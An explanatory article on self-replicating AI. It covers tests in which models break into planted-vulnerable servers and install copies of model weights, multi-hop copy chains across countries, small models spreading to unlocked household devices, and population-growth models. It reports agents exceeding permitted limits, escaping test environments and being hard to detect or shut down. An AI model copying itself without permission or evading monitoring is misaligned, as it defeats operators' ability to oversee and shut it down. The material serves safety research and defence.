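# Self-replicating AI systems: population growth, competition for resources and ways to limit copying

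## What it means for an AI system to copy itself

An AI system self-replicates when it makes further working copies of itself. Most of today's AI systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text that can answer questions and, with the right software around it, operate a computer. The model and the software are both files, so a system that can install programs can, at least in principle, install itself on another computer. Computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked what would happen if many systems copied themselves freely. Some expect the population to grow until it has used up the resources it runs on, and expect people to lose the competition for them. Others think a lack of customers, the size of the models or ordinary computer security would stop the growth much earlier.

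*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for language models, builds on the definition used in earlier experiments, in which a copy runs separately, works as well as the original and is on a device that the system can reach. It adds that the copy must be able to persist in different computing environments. Its scale of difficulty starts below this definition, with a program that duplicates its own file in the same folder, then moves up to a second process on the same machine, a neighbouring virtual machine, remote computers and finally whole networks. The word "copy" is best kept for a separately running duplicate with its own hardware and its own course of action, which excludes a backup file on a disk.

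### What a copy needs in order to run

A working copy of an AI system needs weights, an agent harness, instructions and hardware. The weights are a file of numbers, fixed by training, that determines how the model behaves, so copying the file copies the model. A model with 500 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte, according to *personality self replicators*, an early 2026 essay on agents that might spread by copying much smaller files. The agent harness is the software that lets a model run commands, use tools and keep notes. A language model alone only outputs text, so Raizada and colleagues test the model together with its tools. The instructions are ordinary text that gives the system its role, plus any accumulated notes and history. The hardware provides compute, or processing capacity, usually counted in chips or operations per second.

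An AI agent can copy itself without copying the weights of the model it runs on. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, relies on an outside model, and its agents differ from one another in a handful of text files that total about 50 kilobytes. An agent replicates by placing those files on a second server and starting the harness there. The upload takes about a second on a slow home connection. The company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests, though the agent might then switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run.

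Whoever copies an AI system decides how much of the original to include. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists the options: the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone has the original's trained skills but doesn't know what the original was doing. A copy that includes the whole conversation starts with the same half-finished task and record of the past, and diverges from the original only after that point.

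*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares copying a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, with raising a human child. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and the first 18 years cost 216,000 to 252,000 dollars in the United States. Copying a digital mind is very quick and requires only access to hardware. Unlike a child, the copy starts as an adult and has even what the original learned late in life, provided that this learning is stored in the weights or the notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in tests by the AI company Anthropic, later copies of a small model succeeded more often after reading the notes of earlier ones.

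Unlike an animal, which builds its body out of food, a program cannot make the chips it runs on. Each copy needs a machine that somebody has manufactured, housed and connected, and it needs that machine for as long as it runs. Making the copy may cost almost nothing, but running it costs money every hour. Sotala therefore takes the amount of available hardware as the main limit on a digital population, where for humans he names resources such as food and medicine.

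### Three ways the numbers can rise

An operator can start more copies of a system without the model having any part in the decision, as a company does when demand goes up and it puts the same model on additional servers. An agent can also make copies with permission. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a complicated task. Both kinds of copying are authorised, because the owner and the law allow them. Replication is unauthorised when an agent makes and runs copies that no responsible person has permitted.

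Permitted and unpermitted copying differ very little technically. In an example from *personality self replicators*, a woman called Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent named BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a virtual server, downloads the harness, copies its personality files across and starts the second instance. Every technical step would be the same without Alice's instruction. She might also allow one copy, stop paying attention and later find a bill for forty. An inspector could not distinguish these cases by the software's actions alone, and would need a record of who had allowed what.

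An agent that can copy itself may never try. Researchers distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do, and readers easily mistake a result about capability for one about propensity. Early in 2025, a study at Fudan University in Shanghai drew alarmed headlines because two language models had cloned themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* pointed out that they did so because the researchers told them to. Raizada and colleagues likewise instruct each model to complete a replication task on its own. A pass shows that the model can replicate in that setting, which omits the large obstacle of finding money for hardware, but it is not evidence that the model would try to copy itself without being told to.

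*personality self replicators* proposes two separate sets of tests. One would check whether an agent can open and fund a hosting account, get itself running there and stay up for, say, a week. The other would record how often it does this across a range of personalities, and whether it goes on to make further copies. Even reliable results from both would not be enough to predict how far agents would spread, because that also depends on who is trying to stop them. When Anthropic published its tests in October 2026, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said of the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

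### Why copies are hard to count

The number of AI systems in a deployment depends on what is counted. Suppose that a company runs one model on a cluster of eight chips, serving a hundred customers who each talk to a virtual friend with its own name, memory and manner. The example builds on a remark by Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, that one model on one cluster might hold the conversations of a hundred such friends. There is one system if we count sets of weights in memory, and there are a hundred if we count friends, as Shiller does because he wants the number of individuals that users deal with. Counting chips gives eight, which is a poor answer because a single reply may pass through all of them. Requiring separate hardware and a separate course of action does not settle the question either, because the friends follow separate courses of action but share hardware.

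The number of copies can change while the chips stay the same. If the company loads a second set of the same weights and splits the customers between the two, the count by weights doubles, and the customers notice nothing. If instead ninety customers cancel, the company can give their share of the processing to the remaining ten AI friends, which then reason for longer before answering. The count by friends drops by nine tenths, but the chips do about as much work and draw about as much power as before.

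Copies can also run at different speeds. Sotala observes that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month over a year. But a hundred times the hardware seldom makes a mind a hundred times faster, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel. With f at 95 per cent, a hundred processors make the program only about 17 times faster. This is one reason to expect that spare hardware will be used to run many copies side by side before it is used to run a single very fast one.

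Philosophers face the same problem when they ask which thing, if any, a user is talking to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the physical instance view, on which the individual is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. But operators spread single conversations over several machines, so one chat would involve a series of individuals. On the virtual instance view, the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. If the service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, the chat involves two individuals on this view. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which remains one thing through such a switch. *Where is the Mind?* still favors the virtual instance view.

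Courts would have practical reasons to decide whether an AI system and its copies are one agent or several. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, after which the FBI comes to ask about a defence contractor's network. To decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, they look at the goals involved. If each of two identical twins cares only about herself, punishing one does not deter the other, and the law should treat them as two agents. If each is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, they are one agent for purposes of deterrence, and the penalty has to fall on both.

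For most questions about growth, compute is a better unit than the number of copies. It determines how much work a population can do, how much electricity it draws and how much hardware it takes from other uses, and it does not depend on how copies are counted. The number of minds a given amount of compute can run depends almost entirely on how much each mind is assumed to need. Shiller supposes, for illustration, that the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050 and that a thousandth of this goes to digital minds. If a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations for each second of experience, that is enough for 20,000 minds. Sotala reports an estimate of 10¹⁴ for a mind that need not imitate the brain in detail, which would allow 200 million. For a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces how a particular human brain works, he reports estimates of up to 10²⁵, at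 which the compute for digital minds could not run even one at normal speed.

Compute is also an imperfect measure. Shiller warns that it depends heavily on how much of the time the chips are busy, and that operations on less precise numbers are worth less. Some questions also require counting individual systems. A law that gave every AI system a vote would have to define a single system, and anyone trying to eliminate an unauthorised population has to find every copy, however little compute it uses.

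### The argument for runaway growth

In the late 1940s, before any machine could copy itself, the mathematician John von Neumann designed an automaton that could build another like itself. It contains a description of its own structure, which it follows to build the offspring and also copies into it. By the 1980s, self-copying code had become a practical nuisance in the form of computer worms, programs that send themselves from machine to machine. The mathematical biologist who writes as alexwasburne therefore sees the novelty of AI replication more in how much the copies can do than in the copying itself. Older viruses followed fixed instructions, while a language model can read the code on a device and write new code to suit it. The economic part of the argument goes back to 1994, when the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen to the labour market if brain emulations, or "uploads",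 could multiply at will.

Put together, these strands give an argument in five premises:

1. AI systems can make working copies of themselves.
2. Copying is fast and cheap.
3. Some systems will copy themselves whenever they can.
4. Only a shortage of resources stops them.
5. Competition among the copies then drives incomes down to subsistence and crowds out humans.

Subsistence income, for a copy, is income that just covers the cost of staying switched on.

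Experiments can test whether AI systems can copy themselves, and the answer is changing quickly. Anthropic found that a model called GLM-5.2, and stronger ones, could complete the whole process in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Copying is more likely to be fast and cheap inside a data centre than outside one. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a full model runs to hundreds of gigabytes, and that moving so much data across a monitored company network would probably arouse suspicion.

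The third premise can hold even if most systems have no tendency to copy themselves. If one in a thousand has that tendency and its copies inherit it, nearly all the running systems will descend from that one after enough rounds of copying. *personality self replicators* applies this reasoning to agent files, which can change a little from copy to copy, so the versions that spread best become the most common. The reasoning fails if no system has the tendency initially, or if people find and remove the self-copying systems faster than they multiply.

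That second possibility is why much of the dispute is about the claim that only a lack of resources stops them. Operators, hosting companies and legislators could all step in long before the chips ran out, and the argument assumes that they do not, or that they fail. Demand may also run out before the chips do. Shiller expects compute to be ample for most purposes because demand for uses such as virtual friends is limited, but he still estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His model of consumer demand does not cover agents without an owner. Without regulation, he writes, some of these might reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers.

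Hanson argues that growth in the number of copies would lead to poverty. In Sotala's summary, copying stays profitable until the wage a new copy can earn falls to the cost of its hardware. AI systems would not need any urge to multiply, because owners seeking profit would copy them. The result would be a Malthusian trap, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output and income per head returns to subsistence. Ecologists have a related rule for species that live on the same scarce resource. As alexwasburne describes David Tilman's result, the winner is the species that can replicate when the least of the resource is left. Humans would do badly in such a competition because they need food, housing and two decades of upbringing. But the argument also assumes that humans would have to compete this way, with no property or laws to protect them, and the five premises do not establish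 this.

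## Whether present AI systems can copy themselves unaided

AI systems have made working copies of themselves in experiments, so the first premise of the argument for runaway growth is true in at least a weak sense. The more the researchers did for the system beforehand, the less this supports the rest of the argument. To spread entirely on its own, an agent would have to find a machine with suitable hardware, gain access to it, obtain a set of weights, install the software that runs them, start the copy and keep it running. The copy would then have to do the same. In each of the main experiments, the researchers left some of these steps to the model and did the rest themselves.

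### Copying with access already granted

In a Fudan University study that was published in December 2024 and made headlines in early 2025, the models only had to do the copying. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each a harness and off-the-shelf graphics processors, and told them to replicate. Live Science reported that the Llama model produced a separate, functioning copy in 50 per cent of ten trials and the Qwen model in 90 per cent.

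The models had to work out how their own software ran, make a plan and deal with problems such as a missing file or a conflict between programs. They often handled conflicts by shutting down the other program or restarting the machine. The job took roughly thirty steps, most of them routine for a server administrator. Ten trials are too few to establish a success rate. A model that succeeds in five of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval).

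In March 2025 the Fudan group tested many more systems, including some with only 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. The Fudan group had again given it direct access to the copy's destination. So a fairly small model can install itself on a computer that it already controls, but the Fudan experiments did not test whether it could get control of one.

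*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) breaks the problem into parts and tests each separately. Its tasks fall into 20 families and cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up copies on new compute, and keeping those copies running. In one of the harder tasks, an agent has to place copies of itself across a network, and a copy is then tested on the same task. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the project, found that the models consistently did well at obtaining compute, for instance at navigating the order pages of server rental companies. They struggled with identity checks, with setting up copies on the compute, and with keeping their access to it.

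The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. But the scoring required only one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only about 7 per cent of its attempts can therefore score about 50 per cent, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰, or about one half. This scoring is reasonable for installing a program, which an agent can retry until it works, but more generous for an identity check, where one bad attempt might get the account closed.

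Good scores on individual steps also don't guarantee a good score on the whole process. If six steps each succeed 60 per cent of the time and nobody retries, all six succeed in about 5 per cent of attempts. The AI Security Institute explicitly does not claim that an agent able to do every component task could replicate from start to finish. Air and colleagues cite the institute's later measurements, in which self-replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The 60 per cent is a score on controlled tests, not the chance that an agent would copy itself under real conditions, with real hosting companies and administrators.

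### From break-in to working copy

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps in May 2026. In the main experiments, Air and colleagues set up two separate software environments on one server. The first held the agent and a set of weights, and the second ran a web application with one planted weakness. They instructed the agent once, to take control of the second environment and set up a working copy of the model and harness there, and gave it no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could make another.

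The table shows how many runs reached each stage. Runs in which the model refused the task appear only in their own column. The number before the "B" in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Refused | Attempted | Took control of target | Weights in place | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
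| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

The researchers had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, because Anthropic does not release the Claude weights. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate, which most news reports led with, therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one on a machine it has taken over. Given the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, and two earlier versions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failed in all 132 of theirs. Only the Qwen models in the lower half of the table moved their own weights. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, was one of the smallest and made 16 working copies in 48 runs.

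Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted by Live Science, considers the rate of improvement the new part of the result. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy more than ten times as often as Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. The table shows that Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but got the weights into place in only 8 and had a copy answering requests in 2. Opus 4.6 was no better at taking control, and nearly all of its advantage came afterwards, in moving a very large file, installing the software and getting the model to start. Opus 4.5 usually moved the weights successfully but then usually failed to get an answer from the copy.

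The sample is small, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Using the kind of interval that Air and colleagues use, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. Comparing Claude with Qwen is harder because the Claude models did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen models had to hand the copying to a second agent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B never started that agent in half of the runs in which it had gained control. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text, and they did not tune the harness for any of the open-weight models. The Qwen figures probably underestimate what those models could do with a better harness.

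The percentages also depend on whether refusals are counted. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring capability, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. If they are included, Opus 4.6 succeeds in 29 of 40 runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 59. GPT-5.4 drops to 12 of 82, because it refused more often than it tried. Refusal was erratic, even within a single model, and Air and colleagues regard it as a fragile defence.

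### Copies that make further copies

For a population to grow, the copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues preserved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B exactly as the agent had left them and used them as the attackers in the next round, against a new target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. With one attempt at each target, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. An agent outside the lab could try again, and a better model would fail less often. In another version of the experiment, the agent had to launch its copy without the researchers restarting anything, and 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

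The copies also refused at times, as the original had, but inconsistently. They refused in none of the 114 runs at the second target and in 327 of the 421 at the third. A lineage of copies can therefore stop when one copy refuses to continue. The researchers varied the wording of the instruction, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in refusal rates comes from the copies themselves.

One run took place outside this laboratory set-up, on four rented virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single instruction, which contained no information about the later targets' weaknesses. The agent took over the American machine, moved its own weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the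 Indian one. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

This run shows that a chain of self-copying can cross ordinary internet connections, different hosting companies and national borders. It was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. The researchers had also rented all four machines, given each a suitable graphics processor, put a weakness on each target and arranged for every copy to find the next machine under the same name. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported on a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over and spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and household devices.

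### How much the laboratory made easier

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert and critic of the Palisade study. He thinks the study is probably the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a server and copying itself there. This doesn't alarm him much, because malicious software has been copying itself between machines for decades. The researchers had planted the servers' weaknesses, and O'Reilly likened many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the outcome to be much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

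Air and colleagues concede that each target had one weakness that was easy to exploit, that none had the monitoring and protective software a company would normally install, and that the applications gave away more to an intruder than real ones usually do. But they point out that weaknesses of the same general kinds regularly turn up in real software, and that they mainly wanted to study what happens after an agent has broken in.

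The stage counts in the table partly support that answer. Even Opus 4 broke in every time, so the improvement between Claude models came in the installation, which the planted weakness did not affect. But the installation was also easier because there were no defenders to watch the traffic, end a session or delete a half-copied file. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models have become much better at installing a model on somebody else's machine, but very little evidence about how often they would be left alone long enough to do it.

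O'Reilly also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes after every break-in would almost certainly get the intruder caught before the copying got out of control. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time, and that the copies differed enough from one another to be hard to find with a standard search. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

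That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ten days are a median for all intrusions, and one followed by a transfer of more than 100 gigabytes may well be detected sooner. The point about routine traffic is stronger, but it applies mainly to companies where such traffic is routine. Those companies are also the most likely to own the necessary hardware, which makes it harder to say whether file size protects them. An accounting firm would notice the transfer, but its computers could not run the copy anyway.

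The researchers also gave the agent the name of its target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server that is reachable from the internet, has a weakness the agent can use and contains a large enough graphics processor. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication there, and they did not test it at scale. They note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that they also concede that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately.

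Both sides agree on the facts of the experiment and disagree mostly about how long the obstacles will last. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the study, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. He and his colleagues expect models to keep getting better at breaking in, capable models to keep shrinking and suitable processors to become more common. Defenders will also have better AI tools, and The Decoder treats it as an open question whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. O'Reilly's criticisms describe the test accurately, but several depend on models being large and suitable hardware being scarce.

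### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider the case in which neither of these conditions holds. They look at models with 30 billion parameters or fewer on cheap devices that people connect to the internet at home and then forget about. Such devices are numerous and often badly protected, but each has very little memory and processing power for hosting a model.

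To test whether such devices could run a useful model, the researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes at about 55 dollars each and split a 26-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. At that rate a 500-token note takes more than twenty minutes to write, and an agent that has to read error messages and try again would need days for work that takes an hour in a data centre. The researchers installed the model on the boxes; it did not spread to them on its own.

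The researchers tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices behind a firewall. An agent had to scan the network, reach a device, set up a working model there and continue to the next. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model tested completed the cycle. The researchers had left the devices' access port without a password, so getting in took no skill. They therefore describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

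GLM-5.2 does not seem to have copied itself either. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account of the study, no TV box could hold the model, so it worked from its own server and put a much smaller model, a version of Llama, on the devices. If so, the test has the same limitation as Palisade's results for Claude, in that a strong model spreads a weaker one. The weaker model would then have to continue the copying by itself, which the small models in the study could not yet do.

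Present AI systems could do much of the work, however. Zhou and Freeman report that a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* identifies the 9-billion-parameter model as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and mentions Macs, gaming graphics cards and small Jetson Nano boards among the hardware. Ordinary worms follow fixed instructions and cannot adapt in this way. Notes left by earlier copies also raised the model's success rate from 45 per cent in the first generation to 84 per cent in later ones, according to iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Because the notes are ordinary text, a population could improve in this way without anyone retraining the model.

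The small models could complete many of the steps individually but failed when they had to do all of them in a row. This is expected because the chance of completing the whole sequence is the product of the success rates of its steps. Slow devices make the problem worse because each retry takes so long. According to the researchers' own summary, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, even the least capable model that can complete the cycle is for now too large for the devices to run.

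Saxton (2026) describes a much more modest test in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. He put a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls part of his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, and passed six of eight checks. He had given it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests about any others, but when asked about a garage light that was not on the list, it issued a command to switch the light on. The 4-billion-parameter version, which he thought would probably have got this right, needed more memory than the computer had to spare. One evening's test on one computer proves little about small models in general, but an agent trying to spread would have many opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

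Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They estimate that a population of these replicators might double only every few days, but they have not observed this. The Straits Times reported the first part of the forecast as a prediction that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The original forecast was only that they would match GLM-5.2, whose score came from a simplified test with unlocked devices. Matching that score would not show that a small model could spread among locked devices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a looser estimate of 6 to 12 months for a swarm of such replicators, according to iXBT.

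The forecast also assumes that small models will keep improving, including on long sequences of steps, where they are weakest. Better hardware could also help the forecast come true. According to TechRadar, newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment contain chips made to run small models. But a model small enough for such devices would still have to complete the whole cycle, and none did in the October experiments.

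### Steps that remain unproven outside the laboratory

Replication outside the laboratory might not involve TV boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models may target smart devices* quotes the Anthropic researchers as uncertain what form it will take. They mention a slow population on insecure household devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres at a rapid pace, and a model that cheats people out of computing credit.

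An agent that rents its hardware needs a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. A TechCrunch report, summarised in Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, still lists both among the important obstacles and cites the trouble models had with identity checks in RepliBench. OpenClaw-type agents, which copy a few text files but not the model's weights, face the same difficulty because they need somebody's account with a model provider as well as a server to run on.

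An agent that takes hardware without paying has to find it and get past whoever protects it. Neither Palisade nor Anthropic tested a model against an administrator who was trying to stop it, and Palisade supplied the addresses. The strongest commercial models would also have to obtain their own weights, which the companies guard and which need a lot of specialised hardware to run. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely where somebody has already prepared everything needed to run powerful models. An AI company's internal systems already have suitable servers and software, so an agent there could skip finding and buying hardware, the steps that have been hardest to reproduce in outside tests.

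The copies then have to keep running. The models in RepliBench had difficulty with this, and Palisade's longest chain ran for less than three hours before the researchers switched it off. Albeu reports that when agents have escaped their test environments in 2026, engineers have so far contained the consequences by shutting the models down. Gray worries that a shutdown would no longer be enough once copies were running on several other systems. Nobody has yet shown that a model's copies can keep running on the open internet while people are looking for them.

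## How fast copies could multiply and what would stop them

AI systems that copy themselves could multiply very quickly for a while, but every copy needs hardware, which would eventually limit their growth. How far they would spread depends mainly on how often a copy makes another, how long it runs before somebody shuts it down, and how many suitable machines it can reach. Biologists have long used a few short formulas to relate such quantities, and these work equally well for software.

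### Growth with and without a ceiling

If copies keep making new ones at the same average rate, the population grows exponentially. If N₀ copies double every T days, there will be N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T) copies after t days. Anthropic's researchers estimate a doubling time of a "few days" for small models on household devices. If T is four days, for example, one copy becomes 32 in twenty days, about a thousand in forty and about a million in eighty. Half of that million appear in the last four days, so the population could easily go unnoticed for most of the time it is growing.

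This formula assumes that there is always another free machine. The logistic equation adds a ceiling:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C)

In the logistic equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C), N is the number of copies, t is time, and dN/dt is how fast the number of copies changes. C is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can keep running. The growth rate while the population is small is r, which equals 0.693/T, where T is the doubling time. If T is four days, r is about 0.17 a day. While N is tiny compared with C, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the capacity, each copy adds new ones at half the original rate, and at C growth stops.

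If the hardware in this example has room for ten million copies, one copy's descendants fill 1 per cent of it by day 66, half by about day 93 and 99 per cent by day 120. A thousand times as much hardware, enough for ten billion copies, would delay the halfway point by only 40 days.

### The Code Red worm

The spread of the Code Red worm in July 2001 closely followed the logistic curve. The worm attacked web servers that ran a Microsoft program with a known flaw. Each infected server used 99 parallel processes to try random internet addresses, and infected any vulnerable server it found. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated that an infected server initially found about 1.8 others an hour, which gives a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Growth slowed as more attempts reached servers that already had the worm. Code Red had found most of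 the vulnerable servers some hours before midnight UTC, when its code made it stop spreading.

The evidence is the number of attacks per hour on one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. That number should be proportional to the number of infected servers, because the worm chose addresses to attack at random. Staniford and colleagues ignored repairs during the outbreak and assumed that all servers spread the worm equally well. They describe the fit as a reasonable first approximation.

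An earlier version of Code Red spread slowly because of a bug. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. The number of infected servers grew roughly linearly and never became large. AI agents with identical weights and instructions might waste effort in a similar way if they all picked the same targets, though they could agree to divide up the search.

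The worm returned on 1 August because some infected machines with inaccurate clocks had never stopped spreading it. This time an infected server found only about 0.7 others an hour. Because the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little less than 40 per cent of July's. Eleven days of repairs had slowed the worm a great deal but had not eliminated it, and it kept reappearing every month.

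### When a population shrinks

Copies also disappear, because administrators delete them, bills go unpaid and machines break. Let b be the average number of new copies that a copy makes per day, and d the fraction of copies that stop running per day. On average, a copy then runs for 1/d days and makes R = b/d new copies before it stops, where R is the reproduction number. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. As long as hardware is plentiful, the population's growth rate r is b − d.

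A copy that makes another every four days and runs for ten days on average has a b of 0.25, a d of 0.1 and an R of 2.5. The table shows what happens to an imaginary population of such copies if defenders halve the copying rate, double the shutdown rate or do both.

| New copies per day (b) | Shutdowns per day (d) | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | doubles every 4.6 days |
| 0.125 | 0.1 | 1.25 | doubles every 28 days |
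| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | doubles every 14 days |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.625 | halves every 9 days |

Either measure alone only slows the population's growth, and both are needed to make it die out. Even then, a million copies would take about six months to disappear. The middle rows have the same R but different doubling times because R counts new copies per lifetime, not per day.

A population with R above 1 can still die out by chance, because somebody may delete the first copy before it has made another. If copying and shutdowns happen independently at constant rates, the chance that a single copy's line dies out is d/b, which is 40 per cent in the first row. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in ten thousand. A population is therefore much easier to shut down when it has one or two copies than even a few doublings later.

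*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. The amount of ordinary unapproved software levels off once everyone who wants it has it. Agents can create scripts and more agents, so the total doesn't depend only on the number of employees. Suppose agents make up a share φ of the stock of unapproved items, each agent creates σ new items a month, and the company retires a share δ of the stock each month. The stock then grows without bound when σφ is greater than δ. The company can stop this by raising δ above σφ, without finding every item. The figures in the accompanying graph are illustrative too.

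No laboratory has measured R for self-copying AI under realistic conditions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a reproduction number for unsafe behaviour that spreads between running agents, and warns against taking that number from a benchmark. Limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure all shift the threshold, so operators would have to estimate it for each deployment. The same caution applies to copying. A success rate of one in three against a planted weakness contributes to b, but b also depends on how often an agent finds a target.

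### Copies that help one another

If copies cooperate, the growth rate of a small population may depend on its size. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) compare agents that break into computers separately with agents that pool their work. In their model, each success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost in each round. Agents working separately succeed with probability q, and their population grows if q is greater than μ/κ, whatever its size. If agents share discoveries and try different approaches, their probability of success can rise with their number. A population may then shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

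In one of the model's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent. The group reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents, and any larger population grows. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the agents were safe to run in large numbers.

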